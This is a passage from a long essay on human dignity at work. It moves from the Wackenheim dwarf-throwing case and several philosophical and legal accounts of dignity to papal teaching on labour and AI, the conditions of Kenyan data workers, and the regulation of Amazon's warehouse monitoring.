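Formosa explains two such duties. One is not to damage one's rational capacities for something less important. Kant allowed people to drink at parties, for example, but not to the point of losing control of themselves. Wackenheim didn't break this duty, since he landed on an air bed and did not harm his ability to reason. The other is not to belittle one's own worth or let others belittle it. Kant condemned flattery and grovelling, and said people should not let others "tread with impunity" on their rights.

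A Kantian could say that Wackenheim let the customers treat him as a thing, but he doesn't seem to have been servile. Servile people degrade themselves to win someone's favour, and he spent more than ten years fighting the French state for what he believed were his rights. The duties of respect Formosa describes also mostly concern acts whose main purpose is to express an attitude. Throwing Wackenheim may have been such an act for the customers, but he took part to earn a living.

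Even if Wackenheim did wrong himself, it isn't obvious that the mayor had the right to stop him. Kant put most duties to oneself in the half of the *Metaphysics of Morals* on virtue, and he thought nobody else may enforce duties of virtue. However, his rule against making oneself a mere means for others, which voids contracts of slavery, belongs to the half on law. But Wackenheim was not a slave, because he could resign. Kantians who accept actual consent as the test will probably side with him, provided Fun Production would have stopped when he asked. Those who think that no one can validly consent to contempt have a reason to side with the mayor.

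The account has a well-known difficulty with people whose rational capacities are limited. Dishonest or foolish people keep their dignity because, as Bader points out, all rational beings have humanity, even those without a good will. Infants have at least the potential to reason, but some people with profound cognitive disabilities have never been able to form a plan and never will. Formosa sets severe mental impairment aside and discusses only mature adults. Other Kantians reply that such people belong to a kind of being that normally reasons, but it isn't clear why the abilities of other members of a species should give someone a claim to dignity. Religious accounts avoid the difficulty by tracing everyone's dignity to God, and capability accounts reduce it by basing dignity on more than reason.

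### A duke in a discotheque

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from an older meaning of "dignity": a rank with privileges attached, such as that of a bishop or a duke. Officials couldn't flog a nobleman, and he could expect a hearing before they did anything serious to him. In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), Waldron argues that modern human dignity is this high rank given to everyone, so courts now have to hear a beggar's side as they once heard a nobleman's.

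On this view the mayor has quite a good argument. Someone who holds a rank can't always waive what goes with it. If a judge let lawyers throw her across the courtroom for a fee, her enjoyment of it wouldn't settle the matter, because she would be lowering the office as well as herself. Nobody can resign from being human, as a judge can from her office. But rank also protected people from interference. No mayor would have dared to stop a duke from letting his guests throw him across the ballroom, and if Wackenheim has a duke's rank, he can claim the same freedom.

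Waldron's account handles limited capacities better than Kant's does. A baby who inherited a kingdom was king even while a regent governed in his name. Similarly, a woman with advanced dementia can keep her full rank while a guardian makes decisions for her. Waldron still has to explain why everyone has this rank to begin with. In *One Another's Equals* (2017), he suggests that profoundly disabled people share a human potential that misfortune has kept from developing. That covers everyone, but people who love someone with such a disability may dislike having her worth explained by what she might have been.

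### Humiliation and treating people as inferior

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit starts from humiliation. In *The Decent Society* (1996), he defines a decent society as one whose institutions don't humiliate people. He defines humiliation as any behaviour or condition that gives someone a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. His central example is treating human beings as if they were animals, machines or second-class humans.

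A person can feel humiliated without a "sound reason", as a proud man may when a colleague wins a prize, or have a sound reason and not feel humiliated. So Wackenheim's cheerfulness doesn't prove that the customers weren't humiliating him, and on Frydman's description they probably were. But Margalit also considered what institutions do, and he discussed unemployment as a possible source of humiliation. A state that takes away a disabled man's job, and tells him it does so out of respect for him, may have given him a second sound reason to feel humiliated.

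Whether an insult violates the dignity of people with limited capacities depends largely on whether they must be able to grasp it. If care-home staff dress a man with severe dementia as a clown and laugh at him, he may have no self-respect left to injure. Margalit could say that the man would have a sound reason to object if he understood. He could also say that the staff injure the man's family, or everyone who expects to grow old, but neither of these answers easily explains why the staff have wronged the man himself.

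The political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni thinks the search for a property that gives people dignity has failed. In *Humanity without Dignity* (2017), he asks why it is wrong to treat people as inferiors, and answers that the worst kinds of such treatment are socially cruel because they exploit someone's vulnerability in order to attack their ability to keep an integral sense of self. His examples are dehumanising people, stigmatising them, using them as instruments, and treating them as children or objects.

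Sangiovanni's approach explains why the customers' attitude matters so much. If they threw Wackenheim because they found dwarfism ridiculous, they were stigmatising him and other people with dwarfism. But the government may also have treated him as an inferior by deciding for him what work was acceptable. Officials wouldn't normally tell a boxer of average height that his consent didn't count. The safest reason for the ban is therefore the harm to other people with dwarfism, since the state can act on it without treating Wackenheim as a child.

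A person doesn't need to be good at reasoning to have a sense of who she is. A woman with Down's syndrome who hears her supervisor call her "the pet" has an obvious complaint. The account is weaker for people with hardly any sense of self, though cruelty towards them is still wrong for other reasons.

German judges have avoided the question by refusing to make dignity depend on any ability. According to the standard quoted in *Menschenwürde als staatskritische Absolutheitsregel* (2006), every human being has dignity, regardless of bodily or mental condition, achievements or social status. Nobody can take it away, though others can violate the claim to respect that follows from it. Because this standard is a rule of law, judges can apply it without explaining why it includes everyone.

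### The German object formula

Germany's 1949 constitution begins by declaring human dignity inviolable but doesn't define it. In the 1950s, the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig supplied the best-known test, called the object formula. Bratiloveanu (2014) explains in *Objektformel* that Dürig developed it from Kant's Formula of Humanity. Under this test, the state violates dignity when it degrades a particular human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity.

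Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the principle of human dignity to hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, and after a man in a stolen motor glider had threatened to crash into a Frankfurt skyscraper, Germany passed a law that allowed the defence minister to have an aircraft shot down if someone was about to use it as a weapon. The court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the provision void, partly because the federal government lacked the power to enact it and partly because of the innocent people on board. The court held that the state would be killing these people "as a means to save others" and deciding unilaterally whether they would live.

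Some lawyers had argued that anyone who boards a plane consents to this risk, which the judges called "an entirely preposterous fiction". Others said that the passengers would die anyway, but the court held that a short remaining life has the same protection as a long one. The minister would also rarely know for certain what was happening on board. The judges most strongly criticised the suggestion that the passengers had become part of the weapon, because it treated people as part of a thing.

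They saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only attackers on board. An attacker has chosen his actions and can stop at any time, so the state treats him as responsible for them when it defends others against him.

The judgment may be admirable, but it is hard to derive from Kant's ban on using people merely as means. The surgeon who kills a healthy patient needs the patient's organs, but the fighter pilot doesn't need the passengers for anything, since the plan would work just as well without them aboard. They resemble the spectator whom the usher shoved aside, so it is doubtful that anyone uses them at all. The court instead describes the state treating innocent people as if they weren't there. Kant's requirement to treat persons as ends covers that, but it goes well beyond the ban on using them merely as means.

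The formula is therefore broader than its origin suggests, and the judges have admitted that it is also vague. The court applied it in 1969 in a case about a compulsory household survey. *Zum Menschenwuerdesatz des Grundgesetzes* (2017) recounts that the court qualified the formula in 1970, when it approved secret wiretapping, because people are often objects of social conditions. Taxpayers and witnesses, for example, must obey the law whether it suits them or not. The judges wrote that such general formulas can only indicate the direction in which to look for violations.

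The majority added in 1970 that treatment must express contempt for a person's worth to violate dignity. Three judges dissented, arguing that the state may not treat people impersonally, like things, even with good intentions. The disagreement matters for employment because a manager who uses software to schedule his staff will seldom feel contempt for them.

Later decisions rely less on contempt. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004*, which concerned bugging private homes, the judges held that the police don't violate a suspect's dignity merely by targeting or secretly watching him, but do if the kind of measure they use calls into question his status as a conscious subject. The police may also never listen in on the most private part of someone's life, however serious the crime. Lecture notes from the University of Bonn explain that officials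 can violate dignity without meaning to degrade anyone, if degradation is a foreseeable effect of what they do. The notes list accepted examples of violations, including torture, slavery and denying that someone is equal as a human being.

Lawyers can apply such a list, but its clearest items are far worse than anything that happens in an ordinary office. Wackenheim's job is also a hard case for the formula. Customers threw him like an object, but he also negotiated, complained, sued and appealed. A court that dismisses these actions as irrelevant comes close to calling his quality as a subject into question.

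### Two sceptics

Some philosophers and scientists conclude that the word "dignity" does more harm than good. In *Dignity Is a Useless Concept* (2003), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that appeals to dignity in medicine are either vague slogans or restatements of other principles, above all respect for persons and their autonomy. If a doctor operates on someone without asking, the lack of consent is enough to explain what is wrong. By this standard Wackenheim's case is easy, because he had agreed to be thrown and the government overruled him.

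The psychologist Steven Pinker was angrier in *The Stupidity of Dignity* (2008), where he attacked a volume of essays from President George W. Bush's bioethics council, whose contributors had used dignity to argue against some kinds of medical research. He complained that ideas of dignity vary from place to place, that rulers have used it to justify repression, and that people regularly give it up for other things they want, as when they climb out of a very small car or have a colonoscopy.

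Pinker is right that people will trade composure for other goods, but the last point confuses composure with the dignity that Kantians defend. Gilabert distinguishes status-dignity from condition-dignity, and a patient in a hospital gown hasn't necessarily lost either. He may look undignified, but his doctors must still tell him the truth about his results and ask before they operate. It would be different if they passed his photograph around the canteen.

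Macklin's objection is harder to answer. The best reply is that something can be wrong even when nobody overrides a choice. The care-home staff who dress up a man with dementia don't interfere with any decision he is able to make. Macklin could say that they fail to respect him as a person, but then "respect for persons" has to mean more than respect for autonomy, and it starts to look much like what other people call dignity. The passengers on the hijacked plane are a less useful example, since they presumably don't want to die and Macklin can object on that ground.

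French experience gives some support to the charge of moralism. Frydman, who saw the risk himself, recalled that in 1924 the same court had let a mayor ban a boxing match as brutal and contrary to "moral hygiene". He accepted that ideas of indignity change, and remarked that our ancestors a century ago were more shocked by erotic shows than by the exhibition of people with deformities. He thought the courts could keep the concept narrow, and he didn't think it covered pornography. In 2014 the court relied on dignity again when it let officials ban a show by the comedian Dieudonné because of its antisemitic content. Many people will approve of that result as well, but the objection was to what a performer might say, so the concept no longer applied only to what customers may do to a disabled man.

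A reasonable way to limit appeals to dignity is to ask whoever makes one to say who is treating whom as less than an equal, and how. Frydman could answer by pointing to the advertising, the handle and the choice of performer, but someone who merely finds a show vulgar would have no answer. The same question would rule out many loose claims about undignified work. Cleaning lavatories is dirty, but a cleaner whose employer pays her properly and whose colleagues greet her by name has no complaint of this kind.

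### A saleswoman in donkey ears

Suppose a telesales firm makes the week's lowest seller wear donkey ears every Friday afternoon while colleagues take photographs. The contract mentions the custom, and everyone gets an extra 200 euros a month for accepting it. One saleswoman read the contract before signing, has other job offers, and thinks the custom is silly but harmless.

Anyone who understands dignity mainly as a power to decide for oneself won't interfere with her choice, as long as the firm would let her opt out. On the other accounts, the firm still wrongs her, because it dresses her up to show that she ranks below the others. That gives her a sound reason to feel humiliated, whether or not she does. Since she agreed, she would look unreasonable if she later demanded damages for every Friday, and nobody should tell her that she lacks self-respect. But her agreement doesn't show that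 the firm may offer such terms.

Her colleagues also have a complaint. A man with two children and no other job offers will find it harder to refuse the ears when everyone around him laughs and puts them on, so her consent makes his less free. Wackenheim's consent may similarly have made life harder for other people with dwarfism.

The biggest difference from Wackenheim's case is that the ears have nothing to do with selling insurance. If a labour inspector forbids them, the saleswoman keeps her job and loses at most 200 euros a month. Wackenheim's show consisted of throwing him, so the mayors couldn't ban what they found degrading without ending his job. Most degrading management is also separate from the work itself. A supervisor can stop mocking slow workers or making them beg to use the lavatory, and the firm will still need the same people to do the same jobs. In those cases a worker's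 consent gives the employer a very poor defence, because a ban would take so little from her. Where the degrading treatment is the whole job, consent has more weight, and a government that bans the job anyway should at least help the worker find another.

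## Papal letters on work, from 1891 to the 2026 letter on AI

Many secular accounts of dignity don't easily explain why people who can't reason have it. The Catholic Church answers that God created all human beings in his own image, so a newborn baby has as much dignity as a judge. Since 1891 popes have applied this belief to employment in encyclicals, which are public letters on Church teaching. One pope objected, in almost exactly these words, to treating workers as mere means of production.

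### A wage someone can live on

In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Leo XIII told employers that it is "truly shameful and inhuman" to misuse people "as though they were things in the pursuit of gain" (§20). In discussing working hours, he also condemned greedy men who use human beings as "mere instruments for money-making" (§42). He wanted workers to have rest in proportion to how much their job wears them out, with shorter hours for miners. Kant had a similar worry about servants whose contracts set no limit on their work.

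Leo XIII's most careful argument concerns pay (§§43–45). He was answering the view that an employer who pays the agreed wage has done all he must. Work, he replies, is personal, because a worker's strength belongs to him. If work were only personal, the worker could accept any wage, or none. But work is also necessary, because he can't live without it. Everyone has a duty to stay alive, and so a right to obtain what they need to live, which poor people can do only by working. Leo concludes that a wage must be enough to support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", whatever the two sides agreed. A man who accepts worse terms out of necessity is "the victim of force and injustice".

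Nozick would say that such a man chooses freely as long as nobody has violated his rights. Leo XIII disagrees without siding with the socialists on property. He called private ownership sacred and wanted the law to help more workers acquire property. But he treats the right to live by one's work as a claim on the employer, when it might be a claim on the whole community. If a baker needs 12 euros an hour to live and her bakery can't pay more than 10 without closing, Leo doesn't explain who owes her the other 2.

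Leo XIII also limited what workers may agree to. He wrote that people may not consent to treatment that would defeat the purpose of their existence, because the rights at stake are God's and not their own (§40). He concluded from this that workers must have Sundays free for rest and worship.

### The priority of labour over capital

Ninety years later, in *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II (1981) distinguished two senses of work. In the objective sense, work is what people produce and the technology they produce it with. In the subjective sense, it is the activity of a person who plans, decides and develops by working (§§5–6). A surgeon's work may have more objective value than a street sweeper's, and John Paul II accepted that people may rate it more highly. But he thought the dignity of work comes mainly from the person who does it, and in that respect the two jobs are equal.

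He then argues that the error of early capitalism can return wherever someone treats a worker as an instrument, on the same level as "the whole complex of the material means of production" (§7). He calls this error "capitalism" whoever commits it, so the term can apply to a state-owned shipyard too. Under a centralised bureaucracy, he adds, a worker may feel like "just a cog in a huge machine moved from above" (§15). This was a pointed remark from a Polish pope in 1981, when the Solidarity trade union was challenging Poland's communist government. Unlike Marx and Hermann Cohen, he doesn't think collective ownership is enough to correct the error.

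His alternative is the priority of labour over capital, for which he gives two arguments (§12). The first is that people cause production, while tools are only what they use to do it. Those tools, from the first hoe to the computer, also came from earlier people's labour on what nature provided. The second is that a worker is a person, whereas capital is only a collection of things.

The argument about causes is the weaker one. The work that went into building a loom doesn't settle what a mill owes the weaver who runs it today. Investors also contribute by risking money they could have spent. And as machines do more of the work, it is less obvious that people are the main cause of what a factory makes. The argument about persons avoids all these difficulties because workers, unlike machines, are persons no matter how much they contribute to the product. This was true even of the machinists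 at Watertown who mostly watched their machines run.

John Paul II plausibly means that a firm may not protect its equipment at the expense of its workers. He can't mean that wages should always come before equipment, since a firm that never replaced its machines would soon have no jobs to offer. Suppose that in a heatwave a company cools its servers to 22 degrees but leaves its packers to work at 35, because the heat would break the servers but only make the packers suffer. That company wrongly puts its equipment before its workers, even if its accounts are correct and its packers are well paid.

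He also wrote that owners may hold means of production only if these serve labour, and he looked favourably on proposals for workers to share in ownership, management or profits (§14). He called a just wage the key test of a whole economic system, but accepted that family allowances could provide part of what a family needs (§19), which partly answers the question about the baker's missing 2 euros.

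### What Leo XIV wrote about AI

In *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), Leo XIV applies this teaching to artificial intelligence. He calls the idea that people must earn or justify their worth "particularly insidious" (§51). He argues that people who believe this come to see others as a resource to exploit and forget that they are ends in themselves.

His first concern about AI in decision-making is responsibility. Organisations may hand decisions about employment or credit to systems without mercy or the hope that people can change (§102). If nobody answers for the result, the people it excludes struggle to object because it looks neutral (§103). He argues that every system reflects choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise, so the result isn't neutral (§104). He therefore wants clear responsibility at every stage, from design to use, so that people can find out who must justify a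 decision and repair any harm (§105).

The paragraph on working conditions (§150) is largely a quotation from an earlier Vatican text. According to this passage, AI often forces workers to adapt to "the speed and demands of machines", when machines ought to support workers. AI can also "de-skill" workers, subject them to automated surveillance and confine them to rigid, repetitive tasks. Braverman had made much the same objection to Taylor's instruction cards. Leo XIV gives no figures for how often this happens. He returns to surveillance in §171, warning that whoever collects enough data about people's movements and preferences can predict and influence what they do, often without their knowledge. He asks for clear rules, a way to appeal, and limits on intrusive technology.

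He writes more about unemployment. He objects to innovation that aims only at cutting costs, and sees very high pay for a few specialists alongside falling wages for many others (§151). Technology should relieve people of dangerous or repetitive tasks, but protecting jobs must remain the general rule, because "the human person is an end, not a means" (§152). He expects rich societies to automate quickly while other regions stay stuck with underpaid labour and partial technology, so he doesn't propose one solution for everywhere (§153). He thinks income alone wouldn't replace work, because people would still lose daily tasks, responsibility and a part in their community (§154). He calls on unions to represent new kinds of workers (§155) and wants every introduction of AI to come with verifiable measures to protect workers' jobs, retraining and participation (§156).

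The phrase in §152 of Leo XIV's 2026 letter omits Kant's "merely", as does the Declaration of Philadelphia's statement that labour is not a commodity. Taken literally, the phrase would forbid ordinary employment, such as hiring a baker to bake bread. It also applies poorly to unemployment, because an insurer that replaces its claims clerks with software is no longer using them. Leo XIV needs the other half of Kant's formula, the duty to treat people as ends. That duty could require the insurer to give the clerks notice, retraining and a say in the change, but he would need a further argument to show that the insurer must keep their jobs.

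### The people who label data and screen violent material

Leo XIV's example of exploitation is the work behind AI. He describes people who label data, train models and screen disturbing material for very low wages (§173), and he says that solidarity requires recognising these hidden workers (§109). One might draw boxes around pedestrians in thousands of street photographs so that a car can learn to recognise them. Another might watch videos that users have reported and decide which to remove. Leo discusses these workers under the heading of new forms of slavery, next to children who crush ore for electronics.

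Recent surveys in Kenya, a centre of this work, support what he says about pay. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) includes answers from 134 data workers, collected in December 2025. Their most common monthly pay was 200 to 300 dollars, compared with a national average of 540, and about half of them worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Of the 134, 77 were men, although he writes that these workers are predominantly women. The researchers recruited through a workers' collective, so their sample may not be typical.

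WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes a smaller survey of 57 people that compares pay with what workers need. In the previous month, women had earned about 21,850 Kenyan shillings from their main platform or employer and men about 26,100 (roughly 200 dollars). After allowing for hours, 94 per cent of the women and 72 per cent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover their living and working costs, including internet access and insurance. The women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. Leo XIII drew the same distinction between a wage employers may lawfully offer and one a person can live on.

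Research projects, like technology companies, can pay low rates. *GENDIS* (2026), a project that had people label YouTube comments about gender, paid its Kenyan annotators 10.47 to 13.92 dollars a day. Over 22 working days that would be 230 to 306 dollars, close to what the surveys found. All the Kenyans had been to university, and some had degrees in engineering or law. The Indian annotators received about 4.40 dollars a day, which is not a good wage. The researchers published the rates because they consider pay a central part of research ethics, which is commendable.

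The work is also insecure. The news agency AFP (2025) reported that most people who refine data for AI can lose their jobs from one day to the next. The Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, considers it progress that one company now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. More than 1,000 people lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Sama, a Nairobi firm that did moderation and AI training work for it.

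Of the 134 workers in the larger survey, 89 had seen graphic content at work, 60 of them every day. Those who saw more of it were not paid more, even when their hours and experience were similar. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms*, a 2026 report by GIZ, the German development agency, links such work to mental trauma. Its summary adds that traumatised workers get very limited support and that non-disclosure agreements routinely stop them from reporting harm. In November, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that moderators in Kenya were still in dispute with Meta over harm they say the job caused them.

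Companies dispute parts of this account. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, told AFP that it always warns workers about disturbing topics and lets them stop a task at any time. It also said it offers mental-health support and pays at least the local minimum wage. The right to stop matters because it gives workers some of the control that consent requires. But it protects workers less when they are paid by the task and need the money for rent. Leo XIII made the same point about agreements made under necessity.

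Data workers also often lack the information they need to consent. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* describes Kenyans who worked for the platform Remotasks without knowing that Scale AI owned it. Workers frequently don't know which system they are helping to build. By Kleingeld's standard, someone can't genuinely agree to serve an end she doesn't know about. A woman who labels aerial photographs might or might not object to helping guide weapons, but she can't decide if nobody tells her that her work will be used for that.

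John Paul II distinguishes the direct employer, who signs the contract with the worker, from "indirect employers", the people and institutions whose decisions largely determine what that contract can offer, including governments and multinational companies (§§16–17). He thinks indirect employers bear real, though less direct, responsibility, and that their influence doesn't excuse the direct employer. If a technology company pays a contractor so little for each hour of moderation that the contractor can't afford counselling for its workers, both companies are responsible. Leo XIV's remedies also apply beyond the direct employer, since he asks for transparent supply chains and wants companies and investors to check for risks of exploitation in advance (§179).

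Seeing terrible things at work doesn't by itself violate anyone's dignity. Paramedics and pathologists see them too, and most people admire them for it. A moderator has to watch violent videos, but her company could give her proper training, limits on daily exposure, counselling and a longer contract, and let her speak about what the job has done to her. John Paul II held that workers have a right to conditions that don't damage their health or "moral integrity" (§19). A company that withholds these protections because replacing a damaged moderator is cheaper treats her much like a lathe that its owner runs until it breaks.

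### The argument without God

An atheist can accept much of this argument, including that persons, unlike machines, matter for their own sake, that most people can't live without working, and that a firm therefore may not treat its workers' needs as just another cost. The popes themselves rely on reason as well as revelation. Leo XIII appealed to "natural reason" alongside Christian philosophy, and Leo XIV endorses the view that reason can discover universal values by studying human nature (§56).

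Kant and the popes differ most over where dignity comes from. Kant bases it on rational nature, while Leo XIV calls it a gift from God that doesn't depend on a person's abilities or choices (§50). They also give different reasons for limiting consent. Kant says that someone who sold himself into slavery would cease to be a person who can have duties, and Leo XIII says that such a person would be giving away what belongs to God. Kant and Leo XIII would void many of the same contracts, but someone who believes in neither God nor duties to oneself needs another reason to reject them, such as the pressure that a worker who accepts bad terms puts on her colleagues.

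Leo XIV fears that without a firm foundation, people in power may one day deny rights that now seem untouchable (§56). Belief that humans are made in the image of God hasn't reliably prevented this, as he admits. Church institutions owned slaves, and popes in the early modern period authorised rulers to enslave "infidels". Leo XIV writes that the Church took eighteen centuries to recognise explicitly that slavery is wholly incompatible with human dignity, and he asks for pardon (§176). Leo XIII condemned slavery but thought women "by nature fitted for home-work". Kant had a different foundation and still denied servants and women the vote. Neither foundation seems to have protected people whom its defenders had other reasons to overlook.

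### Too little about labour, or too much

A trade unionist might find Leo XIV's treatment of labour thin. The pope devotes one paragraph to how AI changes the working day, and most of it is a quotation. He asks for workers' "participation" without saying whether they should be able to veto a monitoring system or only be told about it in advance. In his paragraphs on work, he doesn't take up John Paul II's proposals for workers to share in owning and managing firms. One defence is that popes set out principles and leave the details to legislators and unions, but Leo XIII was fairly specific about wages, hours and rest in 1891.

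Other critics think the popes expect too much of work. John Paul II wrote that through work a person becomes "more a human being" (§9) and shares in God's activity as creator. The American theologian Stanley Hauerwas attacked this in a 1983 essay, *Work as Co-Creation: A Critique of a Remarkably Bad Idea*. He thought most work is simply a way to earn a living and be of some use to others, and that people who seek their significance in it risk making it an idol. The German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper had argued in *Leisure, the Basis of Culture* (1948) that people in a society organised entirely around work forget what work is for.

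The objection has some force against Leo XIV. He insists nobody has to earn their worth, but also writes that work "expresses and enhances the dignity of our lives" (§149) and that financial help for the poor can't be the only response to poverty. He can reconcile these statements because he distinguishes the dignity everyone has simply by existing from people's living conditions and their sense of their own worth, which can get better or worse (§52). Work affects only the last two. Still, someone too ill to work may find this distinction less comforting than he intends. Wackenheim, who said that dignity consists in having a job, evidently came to believe something close to what Hauerwas feared.

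The disagreement matters for the people who lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Sama. Leo XIV wants technology to spare people harmful tasks, but he also wants to protect their employment, and for a content moderator these aims conflict. According to WageIndicator, many of the affected workers planned to leave Nairobi because they could no longer support themselves. If Hauerwas is right, a moderator who received two years' pay and never had to watch another killing might have lost very little. Leo XIV would say that she still needed new work and help finding it.

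## Amazon's warehouses and the measurement of every minute

Leo XIV warned in general terms that AI makes workers keep pace with machines. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has described a particular workplace in detail. In November 2019, after press reports about Amazon's French warehouses, CNIL inspectors visited two of them, at Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on the regulator's decision, the two sites then had 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers.

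To time a moulder at Watertown Arsenal, Dwight Merrick had to stand beside him with a watch, and he could time only one man at once. Amazon's warehouse workers in effect time themselves, because the tool they work with records when they use it.

### From a scan to a warning letter

When a worker clocks in, Amazon assigns her to a direct or an indirect task. The four direct tasks are receiving goods, storing them, picking them for orders and packing them. She does these with a scanner, which displays her instructions and reads the barcode on each item. Indirect tasks, such as carrying bins or training new staff, generate less data.

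The system stores the time of every scan, and software uses these times to calculate how many items a worker handles in an hour and how long her scanner goes unused. It also counts mistakes, and Amazon told the regulator that it tracked 43 quality indicators. A supervisor can look up the worker's latest error, the time of each scan, her total for the past hour and any gaps between scans.

A picker might scan 2,100 items in seven hours, then stop for twelve minutes to help a new colleague find the right aisle. After ten minutes without a scan, the system records idle time and shows a blue bar on her supervisor's screen. Amazon told the CNIL that idle time usually means a technical fault, a worker who hasn't mastered the task or an unauthorised break. None of these applies to her, and the record of her scans, though accurate, doesn't include the reason for the gap.

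Suppose that the following week her average falls to 265 items an hour, a drop of almost 12 per cent. At the time of the inspection, workers whose rate fell by more than 10 per cent in a week, or who had too much idle time, received an "awareness letter" and had a discussion about whether they needed retraining. Some workers who received these letters later faced disciplinary penalties.

The 10 per cent rule compares each worker with her own previous week, so it can penalise a good worker. A picker who manages 330 items an hour when well rested and then returns to 290 has dropped by 12 per cent, while a colleague who does a steady 250 hasn't dropped.

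### The fine and the appeal

In December 2023 the CNIL fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The CNIL considered three of the indicators illegal, according to its *Employee monitoring* (2024).

One of the three measures, the "stow machine gun", shows an error when a worker storing goods scans an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one. Silicon UK reported Amazon's explanation that workers need to check the items for damage. The other two measures track pauses. "Idle time" covers gaps of ten minutes or more, and "latency under ten minutes" covers gaps of between one and ten minutes. Amazon said it used the shorter measure around breaks and at the start and end of shifts, when supervisors can't see whether thousands of people are at their stations. SecurityWeek reported that Amazon measured idle time so that it could quickly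 investigate problems in the supply chain, not to control every movement.

The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business could justify a scanner system. It objected to how precisely the system measured pauses, because a worker might have to account for even a brief one. It also thought that keeping a month of detailed records on everyone was excessive, since supervisors could use weekly totals to see which workers needed training. In setting the fine, it took into account that the monitoring put several thousand people under continuous pressure and gave Amazon an advantage over its competitors.

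Amazon's spokesperson replied that such systems are "industry standard" and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency (Kar-Gupta and Van Campenhout, Reuters, 2024). The company called the regulator's conclusions "factually incorrect" when it appealed, according to ThePrint's *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring*. But it promised to switch off the speed alert, raise the threshold for idle time from 10 minutes to 30 and keep the data for 7 days instead of 31.

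The appeal went to the Conseil d'État, which had upheld the ban on Wackenheim's show thirty years earlier. On 23 December 2025 it found the indicators lawful but the 31-day storage unlawful, and cut the fine to €15 million. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, summarises the ruling, and PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* gives more of the reasoning. The judges held that the speed alert is for finding errors and doesn't set the pace of work. They thought the idle-time measure proportionate because it starts only after ten consecutive minutes and doesn't affect statutory breaks. They accepted the latency measure because it covers only the moments around scheduled breaks. But Amazon hadn't shown why it needed to keep each indicator for a month, and the court called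 this "serious negligence".

The ruling is persuasive about the speed alert. Software that warns a worker she has gone too fast to notice a cracked bottle is closer to a spellchecker than to Merrick's watch. Idle-time tracking is harder to judge because much depends on how the supervisor responds. The same blue bar may prompt him to ask whether the scanner has broken or to demand that the worker explain a trip to the toilet.

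Both the regulator and the court took Amazon's performance targets as given. They asked whether the company needed so much data to meet them and whether the intrusion was proportionate. Their decisions would do little to help a worker who thinks the targets themselves are inhuman.

### The workers' tricks

For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years studying workers at Amazon's warehouses, interviewing 16 people and following workers' online communities. They found that the labour the system tracks often differs from the labour people put in, so someone has to sort out the difference. Workers felt that the company treated them as numbers, and they had ways of getting around the system, which they called "tricks".

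Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks with an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who took a job in a factory and studied the games his coworkers played. The main one was "making out", which meant beating the quota to earn as much as possible. Winning made a tedious job bearable, and Burawoy thought that neither the money nor pressure from management explained how absorbed people became. But the game also made them produce more for the company, so they were serving the system while escaping from it. Cheon and Erickson therefore distinguish resistance that includes some consent, active or passive, from resistance without any.

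Burawoy's observation makes it harder to tell what workers have consented to. A picker who races her own record all afternoon is taking part willingly. But she has chosen a way to get through the shift and may not have agreed to the target, just as passengers who play cards on a delayed train haven't agreed to the delay. A manager shouldn't take enthusiasm on the floor as approval of the target.

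Sixteen interviews can show how workers understand the system, but not how common the tricks are. People who discuss their job online may also feel more strongly about it than their colleagues do.

### Injuries and exhaustion

In December 2024 a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders published a report on safety at Amazon, *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*. It calculated that the company's American warehouses had recorded over 30 per cent more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. It also described an internal Amazon study from 2020, Project Soteria, which had found a link between the pace of work and injuries, and accused managers of rejecting the changes the study's team proposed. Amazon called the report "wrong on the facts". It said that its injury rate had fallen since 2019 and that other analysts in the company had found the Soteria study flawed.

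Both sides may be right about the rates, since a rate can fall for years and still be above average. The dispute about Soteria matters more for dignity, because it concerns what Amazon knew.

Amazon also denies that it has fixed quotas. It said so in June 2024, when California's labour commissioner fined it about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, and said it judges people over a long period and against the whole site's performance. This may be kinder than a fixed number, since a bad day counts for less. But a standard that depends on colleagues' results rises when everyone speeds up. It also means nobody can tell a worker at the start of a shift how much will be enough, whereas the machinists at Watertown had their allowance in writing.

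Injuries leave medical records, but researchers usually learn about exhaustion by asking people. Eurofound has linked algorithmic monitoring of performance to strain and exhaustion, and there are three possible explanations. Being monitored may wear people out. Employers may also monitor most closely in jobs that are tiring anyway, since a picker who walks all day would be exhausted even without a scanner. Or tired workers may fall behind and so attract more attention from their supervisors. Comparing people in the same occupation helps with the second explanation but not much with the third. A better study would follow the same workers before and after their employer installs the software, and compare them with workers at a similar site that gets it a year later.

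*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2022), by the psychologist Daniel Ravid and colleagues, combined 94 samples totaling more than 23,000 people. It found that monitoring increases stress, and found no evidence that it improves performance. If this holds in warehouses, employers who monitor people to make them faster are causing stress without gaining speed. The finding doesn't bear on Amazon's other aim of catching errors.

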